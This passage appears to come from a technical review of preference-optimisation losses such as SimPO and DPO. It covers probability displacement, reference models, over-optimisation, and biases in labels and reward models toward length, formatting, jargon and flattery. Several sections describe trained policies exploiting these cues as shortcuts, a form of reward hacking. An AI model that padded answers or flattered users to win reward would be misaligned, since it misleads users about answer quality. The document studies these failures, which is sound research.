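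Many of the outliers are formatting tokens or function words. After SimPO on OLMo, whitespace made up 32% of the outliers, nearly all of it line breaks, and the end token also appeared. On Mistral, full stops, line breaks and "the" were the most common. A policy could learn layout or length through tokens like these. But they are common in all text, so without their overall frequencies one can't tell whether training affected them disproportionately.

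Im and colleagues overstate the effect of low probability when they explain the outliers. They note that a token's gradient contains one over its probability, so very improbable tokens dominate, but the gradient of the probability itself shrinks in proportion. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score in the output layer is one minus its probability. A token with a probability of one in ten million therefore gets a gradient about twice as large as a token with a probability of 0.5, not millions of times larger.

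They also argue that outliers explain why answers improve while chosen responses lose probability, since a policy rarely samples improbable tokens. This is plausible, but their results don't show that reducing outliers improves answers. On Mistral, the average outlier fell by 6.0 with N-DPO and by 4.1 with DPO. The overall fall per token was also larger with N-DPO, yet N-DPO scored better. Its learning rate was three times that of DPO.

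### Changing the shape of the reward

AlphaPO leaves the pair's total alone and changes how the reward depends on probability:

$$r_\alpha(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(1-\bar p^{\,-\alpha}\big)$$

As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's reward. A positive α makes the reward more sensitive to probability changes when a response is improbable, so training pushes harder on the less probable response in a pair. When the policy ranks a pair wrongly, the less probable response is the chosen one, so its probability is more likely to rise. Once the ranking is correct, training pushes harder on the rejected response.

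This doesn't penalise a fall in both responses' probabilities. With α = 0.25 and β = 2, the three earlier routes give reward gaps of 1.86, 2.27 and 2.58, and the largest gap occurs when both probabilities fall. Any reduction in displacement must therefore come from how training proceeds.

Gupta and colleagues varied α from −2 to 2. The probability of chosen responses fell least at the extremes, where the gradient on correctly ranked pairs nearly vanishes. The win rate was highest at a slightly positive α instead, where they report less of this displacement than with SimPO. They conclude that some displacement helps but too much does harm.

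AlphaPO's gains over SimPO were modest. With PairRM labels, it raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 42.1% to 45.4%. With ArmoRM labels, the rate rose from 51.7% to 53.0% for the same model and from 73.7% to 74.1% for Gemma 2 9B, though Gemma's raw win rate was lower than with SimPO. AlphaPO also had an extra setting, α, which Gupta and colleagues tuned separately for each model.

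### Shortcut or side effect

A fall in the probability of chosen responses is a side effect of a loss that contains only the difference between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. It isn't a shortcut in the sense defined earlier, because it isn't a feature of an answer. The policy uses a shortcut if it produces that difference by changing the probability of line breaks, stock phrases or other features that don't make answers better.

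The side effect can be harmless because a policy almost never reproduces a particular long response. A 300-token response with an average log-probability of −1.0 has a probability of $e^{-300}$, so lowering that probability further has no visible effect by itself. The quality of the policy's answers depends on which responses gain probability instead. The chosen response may also be worse than what the policy could write, since its label means only that it was preferred to the rejected one.

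Raising the probability of chosen responses can make answers worse. When Im and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 using DPO with an added imitation term, its length-controlled win rate fell from 18.8% to 4.1%, probably because the term pulled the model towards UltraFeedback responses weaker than its own. The same term raised Mistral's average benchmark score by 3.9 points, so whether imitation helps depends on the model and the metric.

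Displacement is more dangerous when few alternatives are acceptable. A good chat answer has many good paraphrases, but the alternative to a refusal may be a harmful answer, and the alternative to a correct number is usually a wrong one. To investigate the GSM8K losses, one could score correct solutions token by token before and after SimPO training and check which tokens gained probability at each step. If wrong numbers gained probability, displacement would be a likely cause. If other correct wordings did instead, the chat template or the final-answer format would be more likely.

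## What the missing reference model changes

SimPO's loss contains no term for how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the policy could widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses without producing better text, the loss would not discourage it. Meng and colleagues concede that without a reference model, a policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate, but they say they never saw this happen with proper tuning.

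Researchers usually measure this movement, or drift, as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. A large drift does not necessarily mean that the policy has learned a shortcut, since its answers may have improved, and a policy can learn a shortcut such as padding its answers without drifting far.

### What a reference model adds to the loss

Gupta and colleagues put a reference model back into SimPO. As in DPO, it acts as a separate margin for each pair, and γ becomes

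$$\gamma'=\gamma+\beta\big(\bar s_w^{\,\text{ref}}-\bar s_l^{\,\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\bar s^{\,\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's average log-probability per token. In the worked pair from the first section, the starting averages were −1.0 and −1.2. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the margin becomes 2.0, or 1.2 if the labels are reversed. In both cases the gap between the averages has to move by 0.8 from where it started. Under plain SimPO it has to move by 0.6 in the original pair and by 1.0 in the reversed one, so SimPO pushes harder on pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly.

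For fixed pairs, the reference model's log-probabilities are constants. With or without a reference, the loss therefore varies only with the gap between the policy's average log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. If both averages fall by 0.5, neither version of the loss changes. The reference model determines how wide each gap should be, but it doesn't pull the policy back towards the starting model.

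This seems to contradict the derivation of DPO, which starts from an objective with an explicit penalty on drift. But the derivation assumes that the data cover all the responses the policy might give, and no real dataset does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a prompt that has three possible responses. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and the third never appears in the data. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore give the same loss as 5%, 5% and 90%, whatever probability the reference model gives the third response.

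In another experiment, a small recurrent network was trained to choose paths through a decision tree, using a few demonstrations and a single preference pair. DPO and two other losses that use a reference model all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the training data. The example is deliberately extreme, but preference datasets also cover only a tiny share of possible answers.

### How far SimPO models move

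Meng and colleagues measured how far Mistral 7B Base drifted from its starting point on held-out chosen responses after training with DPO and with SimPO. They describe SimPO's drift as reasonably small. Raising β reduced drift for both methods, but more sharply for DPO, as one would expect if β partly controls how far DPO's policy moves from its reference. The policies with lower β drifted further but had higher length-controlled win rates. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak starting model may have little benefit.

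These measurements compare the two models only on existing chosen responses, not on answers the trained policy writes. A policy could stay close to the starting model on those responses and still have moved further from it in the kinds of answer it now tends to write.

Meng and colleagues attribute the small drift to a low learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the ability of pretrained models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They tested the effect of the learning rate by training Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B with several values. The scores for maths (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU) come from prompts without worked examples, so they differ from the GSM8K scores in the previous section.

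| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| | 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | before training | 51.1% | 87.4% | 72.7% |
| | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7% | 88.3% | 72.2% |
| | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4% | 88.0% | 72.2% |
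| | 10⁻⁶ | 71.0% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised Llama's chat score by 9 points and lowered its maths score by almost 20. This suggests that the learning rate explains much of SimPO's damage to maths in this setting. Gemma lost almost nothing at any of the three rates, so the starting model matters as well.

A reference model would probably not have prevented Llama's decline in maths. The starting model scored 68.7% on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt. After training on labels from the same reward model, the score fell to 55.7% with SimPO and 54.5% with DPO, which uses a reference model. Adding an imitation term to SimPO kept the score at 64.1%, but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

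### SimPO as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

DPO has a derivation from reinforcement learning, whereas Meng and colleagues built SimPO from practical arguments. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply a similar derivation for SimPO. They start from an objective that rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible responses:

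$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. The remaining steps follow DPO's derivation. Solving for the reward gives $\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x)$, and the second term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The probability that the chosen response is preferred becomes $\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$, which contains no reference model.

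This is the summed score from CPO's preference term, not SimPO's average. Çağatan and Akgün say that length normalisation and the margin do not follow from the derivation; they add both afterwards for practical reasons. They describe the normalisation as a temperature α that depends on response length, but the terms in $Z(x)$ would then differ between responses of different lengths and no longer cancel. The derivation therefore explains why a loss can omit the reference model better than it explains SimPO itself.

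It also resembles Xu and colleagues' derivation of CPO, which assumes a uniform reference model. Over a finite set of $N$ responses, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is $\log N$ minus the entropy, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising this divergence. A uniform distribution over token strings produces gibberish, so on this reading the objective regularises the policy towards random text, whereas RLHF regularises it towards a model that already writes well.

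### Online experiments with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether the entropy objective works in online training, where the policy generates new answers throughout and a separate reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models from 2023, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sampled answer with others to the same prompt. GPT-4o mini judged the models' summaries against reference summaries.

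Ordinary RLHF and the entropy version differ in what they add to the reward model's score $r_\phi$:

$$r_{\text{KL}}=r_\phi-\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad r_{\text{entropy}}=r_\phi-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta$$

The entropy bonus grows as the policy's answer becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, an answer with an average log-probability of −1 gets a bonus of 0.1, and one with an average of −3 gets 0.3. If the bonus were not divided by length, the policy could also raise it by writing longer answers.

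The comparison runs with a KL penalty performed well at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but the entropy runs over-optimised at that rate for all three sizes. Lower rates fixed this for only two of them.

| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | over-optimised | stable at 10⁻⁷, better than the starting model |
| Pythia 2.8B | over-optimised | over-optimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, never better than the starting model |
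| Pythia 6.9B | over-optimised | stable at 10⁻⁷ |

Oddly, the middle-sized model (2.8B) did worst. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so they can't rule out chance, although this model failed with all six entropy coefficients they tried.

The entropy bonus did not make the successful runs stable. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1B model did about as well with its coefficient set to zero. The bonus shrank over time in stable runs and grew in over-optimised ones.

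Çağatan and Akgün also compared each policy with its previous version. With a KL penalty, the steps between successive versions stayed bounded. With an entropy bonus, they kept growing, even in some runs that looked healthy at first. Tightening the algorithm's limit on each update from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't prevent this growth in the 2.8B model. They attribute the difference to the KL penalty growing as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards the policy more as its answers become less probable.

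They also reversed the sign, which gave the policy a bonus for more probable answers. The added term, $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta$, has the same form as SimPO's implicit reward. The 1B model could now train at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. Its win rate at 0.05 was competitive with ordinary RLHF, but no coefficient worked for the 2.8B model.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the entropy bonus contributes to the instability. The evidence is mixed, because a reversed bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 also left the 1B model too unconstrained. That run had no entropy bonus, so too little constraint may be enough to cause over-optimisation. The 2.8B results are even harder to interpret. Small coefficients stalled learning and large ones led to over-optimisation, roughly the reverse of the pattern at 1B.

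These online runs test the objective behind the derivation, not SimPO's loss, because the reward comes from a separate model. They also reveal little about length, since summaries could have at most 53 tokens. They are evidence that online training needs something to pull the policy back, and that entropy doesn't do this.

### Why offline SimPO may be safer

Çağatan and Akgün hypothesise that SimPO succeeds offline, even if the entropy objective fails online, because fixed data and the target margin together partly replace the reference model. With fixed pairs, the policy doesn't train on new answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes. The margin γ replaces the margins that a reference model would supply.

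To support the second half, they plotted the reference model's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses during DPO training of Pythia 1B. The gap stayed within a fairly narrow range, which a fixed margin could approximate. But they plotted batch averages, which vary much less than individual pairs do. The summed log-probabilities of a 200-token and a 100-token response can differ by −80, as in the worked example, and the fixed margin γ can't reproduce that variation between pairs.

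In another experiment, Pythia 1B was trained offline with SimPO on TL;DR. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO in the same setup, SimPO over-optimised at all five margins tested, from 0 to 2. The log-probabilities of the training responses fell sharply, and larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO performed much better, and a suitable margin helped.

This is the most direct evidence that leaving out the reference model has a drawback, since SimPO needed a lower learning rate than DPO. It also weakens the hypothesis, because fixed data and, in four of the five cases, a positive margin didn't prevent over-optimisation. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that offline stability depends on the learning rate, the margin and the model's capacity together, and that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The learning rate seems to have mattered most in both their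 experiment and Meng and colleagues' experiment with Llama.

### Over-optimisation with a reference model

DPO's tolerance of a higher learning rate in that experiment doesn't mean that it is safe from over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of the same three sizes on TL;DR with three losses, all of which used a reference model. If $m$ is β times the policy's log-probability gap minus the reference model's, the losses are:

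- DPO: $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the gap widens.
- SLiC: $\max(0,\,1-m)$, which is zero once the gap reaches the target. Unlike the SLiC-HF loss described earlier, this version includes a reference model.
- IPO: $(m-1)^2$, which rises again if the gap overshoots the target.

The experiments covered seven values of β for each loss and model size, allowing different amounts of drift. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, win rates rose with drift and then fell. Many of the runs that drifted furthest did best after only a quarter of an epoch, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing.

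The size of the problem depended on the model and the loss. The 1B model drifted most and began to over-optimise almost at once. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO drifted less, and at 6.9B parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. Since all three losses had the same reference model, the shape of the loss must matter too. IPO is the only one of the three that penalises a gap that is too wide, which may be why it did better. SimPO's loss does not penalise wide gaps, because its margin is a soft minimum with no upper limit.

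Rafailov and colleagues fitted the rise and fall with a curve that earlier researchers had used for RLHF with a separate reward model:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where $R$ is the win rate and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This halved the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than this particular formula. They saw similar trends with DPO and SLiC for Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH dialogues.

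Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate for models of a given size. Similarly, in SimPO, larger margins continued to raise accuracy after answers had begun to get worse. A developer who watches only loss and accuracy could miss over-optimisation with either method.

### How much of the reward is length

To see how far length accounts for the implicit reward, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to answers that each policy had written:

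$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\hat\gamma\,|y|+\epsilon$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ is a fitted slope, unrelated to the target margin. Length explained much more of the reward for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. At every size, it explained more when β kept the model close to its reference. These results suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies more on simple features such as length.

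That fits the earlier argument about simplicity bias, but the regression has the same weakness as the one by Park and colleagues, because this reward tends to grow with length on any policy's own answers. The effect of limited drift could also arise because training has changed every token's probability by a similar small amount, which would make the total reward almost proportional to the number of tokens.

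With Park and colleagues' length penalty added to DPO, the 2.8B model's win rates still rose and then fell as drift increased, and the decline may even have been steeper. Length therefore can't be the only thing over-optimised policies exploit, and a method that controls length can still over-optimise.

### Comparisons with matched tuning

Comparing published scores for DPO and SimPO is a poor way to judge the reference model's effect, because the methods also differ in length normalisation, margin and tuning. Meng and colleagues searched three values of β for DPO, but two of β and six of γ for SimPO, which gave SimPO up to four times as many combinations at each learning rate. In their four main settings, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's.

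Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared the methods more evenly. They fine-tuned each starting model in the same way, then tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. Their main tests used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and TL;DR, and they repeated the UltraFeedback setup with Mistral 7B. After tuning, every other method, including SimPO, performed similarly to DPO or worse.

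The larger difference was between pairwise losses, which compare the chosen response with the rejected one, and pointwise losses, which raise the score of one and lower the score of the other separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. Pairwise losses did better in general, even though two of them had no reference model and three of the four pointwise losses had one. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the difference mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, and attribute it to how the losses interact with prompt-specific biases.

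This counts against the idea that dropping the reference model makes answers much worse, and equally against the claim that it makes them better. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because two policies with the same length-controlled win rate can still differ in how much they pad their answers, flatter the user or use formatting.

Two ablations by Meng and colleagues, SimPO with γ = 0 and DPO with length normalisation, allow a closer comparison because their losses differ only in the reference model.

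| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: with reference | Without | Arena-Hard: with reference | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Base | 21.0% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.7% | 30.9% | 15.6% | 20.5% |

Using a reference model raised the Base model's scores and lowered the Instruct model's by several points on both benchmarks. Differences in β or learning rate could explain part of this, but the results don't support a general advantage for training with or without a reference model. With a tuned margin γ, SimPO matched length-normalised DPO on the Base model at 21.5%, so a fixed margin can apparently replace the reference model's contribution there.

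### What the reference model prevents

In an offline preference loss, the clearest benefit of a reference model is that it keeps long responses from starting at a disadvantage. SimPO gets much of the same protection from length normalisation. A reference model may also let training tolerate a higher learning rate, though the evidence comes from one small model on one summarisation task.

A reference model doesn't stop a policy from learning a shortcut that the labels favour. Park and colleagues' DPO policies were trained with one and still learned to write longer answers. The reference model subtracts a constant from each pair's log-probability gap, and this doesn't change which features can lower the loss.

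The explicit KL penalty in online reinforcement learning is a stronger safeguard because it applies to the answers the policy currently generates and grows as they become less like the starting model's. But it limits how far the policy can move, not the direction. For example, a small change in the probability of the end token can make answers much longer while adding little KL divergence.

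## Formatting, flattery and other cues in preference data

Preference labels can also favour lists, bold type, flattery and other features that don't make an answer better. Nearly all the evidence on these cues comes from separate reward models, or from policies trained with DPO or online reinforcement learning. It applies to SimPO mainly because similar reward models and judges often label SimPO's preference pairs.

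### Length in labels and reward models

Researchers studied length before most other cues. *A Long Way to Go* trained reward models on three datasets, then used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against those reward models. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, which ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes; and RLCD, which contains dialogues in which different prompts made a model write a better and a worse answer.

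| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Tokens per answer before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens per answer after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The reward models depended heavily on length even though the labels favoured it only mildly. WebGPT had the weakest length bias in its labels but the strongest correlation between reward and length. Its labels were also the hardest to predict, so there may have been little else for the reward model to learn.

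For the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Stack's figure is higher partly because its answers started close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets. Ordinary PPO reached 58%, 58% and 63%.

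Annotators' preference for length doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must have changed more than length, perhaps because the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the easiest way to write more was to be more descriptive.

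Balancing the data by length gave mixed results. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%. Yet the policy trained against this less accurate model beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons, with answers of 148 tokens instead of 257. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed.

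### Lists, bold type, links and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared chosen and rejected responses in four preference datasets. Both human labellers and GPT-4 favoured bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative opening such as "Sure", and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the human labellers did not. These biases were weaker in UltraFeedback, possibly because its fine-grained criteria have little to do with format.

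To isolate each pattern, they removed it from 200 responses that contained it. The table gives the share of pairs in which a judge or reward model preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. A judge with no preference would score 50%.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link | Affirmative opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
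| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Zephyr (DPO's implicit reward) | 37.5% | 50% or 82% | 26.5% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

ArmoRM's result matters for SimPO because Meng and colleagues got their best Llama 3 results with ArmoRM's labels, which may have favoured bold type. But the 98% figure measures only how often ArmoRM preferred the bold version, not by how much. A tiny bonus for bold type would rarely change which of five sampled answers scored highest.

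Zephyr is the only model in the table whose reward comes from a policy's own probabilities. DPO training on UltraFeedback didn't give it a preference for bold type. Its result for lists is unclear, since the paper's summary gives 50% and its detailed results give 82%. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on UltraFeedback pairs, it preferred bold type in 89% of cases and lists in 92.5%. The two models had different starting points and the pairs were selected differently, so the training method may not explain the difference. Still, one can't assume that an implicit reward learns the same formatting preferences as a separate reward model.

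### How little biased data suffices

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained the pattern under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in the pattern, and the response with the pattern was always labelled as preferred. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on the mixture.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
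| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, there were at most about 500 added pairs. They were unusually effective because the two responses in each pair differed only in the pattern, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them, and because the rest of the data contained no examples of the pattern to contradict them. In ordinary preference data, some rejected responses also have lists, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect.

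### From biased rewards to formatted answers

Zhang and colleagues next trained policies using a reward model with both injected biases. For offline DPO, they paired the best and worst of five sampled answers, as in SimPO's Instruct setup. Iterative DPO repeated this with new answers in each of three rounds. The last two rows show models from other groups, trained from the same starting model with reward models that had no injected pairs.

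| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO, other group | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| PPO, other group | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Offline DPO increased formatting, and the online methods increased it further. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did after 60,000, so the later increase came from sampling new answers rather than from using more prompts. The online methods can keep exploiting a reward model because each round includes answers that are already more heavily formatted as a result of earlier training.

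The other groups' models suggest that such biases can arise without deliberate injection. One of these models used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy trained on the injected biases. However, the other groups' reward models had more training data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

Win rates rose along with formatting, and length control doesn't correct for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for lists and bold type, so some of the gain could come from formatting. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but preferred A once it had bold type or lists.

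Selection also increases formatting, even without training. When the biased reward model picked the best of several answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share of picked answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. SimPO's Instruct pairs come from the same kind of selection, so their chosen responses would contain more formatting whenever the reward model scores it higher.

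### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used controlled edits to test five cues: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each cue, they collected 100 questions and used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to produce two versions of an answer, one with more of the cue. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

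They compared these judgements with those of four reward models (2 to 27 billion parameters) and three language model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They did not train a policy, so the results concern only the labels such models would give.

Across all five cues, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. For structure, they disagreed on only about 15%. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases, and people mostly did too. Judged by human preference, lists mostly improved the answers to these questions, while jargon and vagueness were shortcuts.

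The language model judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Reward models chose it about as often as people did, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe as mirroring human tendencies. But the reward models agreed only weakly with people about when the flattering answer was better. They disagreed on 40.6% of the flattery pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

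All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, labellers chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. The reward models strongly preferred jargon, though the labels favoured it only slightly.

On the edited pairs, the five cues had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the opposite signs matter more. On average, people slightly disliked the cues that the reward model rewarded.

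### Answers that ignore the image

A policy can also learn to neglect part of the prompt. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, on 10,000 preference pairs. They repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, which tests for false statements about images.

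The labels depended on the images, but the policy apparently learned just as much from the text. A confident or detailed answer may look better whatever the picture contains. The comparison is limited, though, because DPO with images raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, leaving little improvement to attribute to the images.

Their remedy adds a second kind of pair, with the same question $q$ and answer $y_w$ but two images. One is the original, $m_w$, and the other is a random crop, $m_l$, that lacks much of the relevant detail:

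$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_w,q,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(m_l,q,y_w)\big)$$

The answer is the same on both sides, so the policy can't use its length, layout or tone to tell them apart and has to use the image. It could still learn a new shortcut, such as giving every answer a lower probability when an image looks cropped.

The full method, mDPO, also includes a term that discourages a fall in the chosen response's probability. mDPO raised Bunny's score to 2.96. Without the image pairs, the score was 2.36, so the pairs accounted for most of the gain. On questions with a false premise about the image, the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO.

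On AMBER, another benchmark, the share of Bunny's answers with false statements fell from 58.9% with DPO to 37.7% with mDPO. The share of real objects that the answers mentioned also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%, so Bunny may have made fewer mistakes partly by saying less. For LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with false statements fell from 34.5% to 24.5%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell less than Bunny's, from 55.1% to 52.4%.

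### Why length normalisation doesn't help

Suppose a user asks what to check before a long drive, and a labeller compares two 60-token answers that name the same six things in the same order. One is a paragraph with six linking words, such as "then" and "also". The other is a list with six list markers in place of those words, and the labeller chooses it.

If the 54 shared tokens have the same log-probabilities in both answers, each linking word has −1.0 and each marker has −1.5, then the list's total log-probability is lower by 3 and its average by 0.05. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1.6$, SimPO's reward gap is −0.10, the loss is 1.87 and the pair's weight is 0.85.

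Dividing both totals by 60 has the same effect as using a summed reward with $\beta=2/60$. It rescales the difference between the answers, but the same tokens still produce that difference. The update raises the probability of list markers and lowers that of linking words, because the two answers differ in no other way. If the labeller had chosen the paragraph, the policy would learn to avoid lists instead.

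The target margin $\gamma$ makes the required change large. For the gap to reach 1.6, the list's total log-probability must exceed the paragraph's by 48. The six markers can contribute at most 9 of this, even if their probabilities rise to 1. If the shared tokens don't change, each linking word's log-probability must fall by at least 7, which divides its probability by about 1,100. In real training, the shared tokens would absorb some of this change because they follow different text in the two answers.

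A reference-free reward can also favour formatting before training starts. If the starting model writes many lists, each list marker might have a log-probability of −0.2, and the list would start with a reward 0.16 higher than the paragraph's. Under DPO, both rewards would start at zero. Later markers in a list are often easy to predict, so averaging could favour lists slightly, though this depends on the model and prompt.

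Flattery works the same way. An opening such as "What a great question" can replace a neutral one of equal length. Like list markers, flattering openings suit almost any topic, so a preference for them could easily spread across topics.

None of the experiments described here trained a policy with SimPO or ORPO and then measured formatting or flattery in its answers. A direct test would train one policy with DPO and another with SimPO on the same pairs, sample answers before and after training, and count lists separately for prompts where a list helps and prompts where it doesn't. Repeating the test with edited pairs whose two answers are equal in length would show whether the implicit reward had learned the cue itself.

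### Repairs to data and reward models

SimPO has no separate reward model, but it could use labels from one that has been corrected to ignore a cue such as formatting. The simplest correction is to delete the pairs that contain the cue from the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a reward model that has two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. The model is trained so that the sum of the outputs predicts the labels, while a penalty pushes the quality output's correlation with the number of bold words or list items towards zero. The last four columns give accuracy on parts of RewardBench, excluding pairs where formatting could affect the result.

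| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias but also 57% of the data, and accuracy fell in all four categories. The two-output model removed almost as much bias with little loss of accuracy. It needed an adjustment for rare patterns, because many training batches contain no bold type, which makes the correlation unstable. Without that adjustment, correcting for bold type alone lowered chat accuracy to 81–84%.

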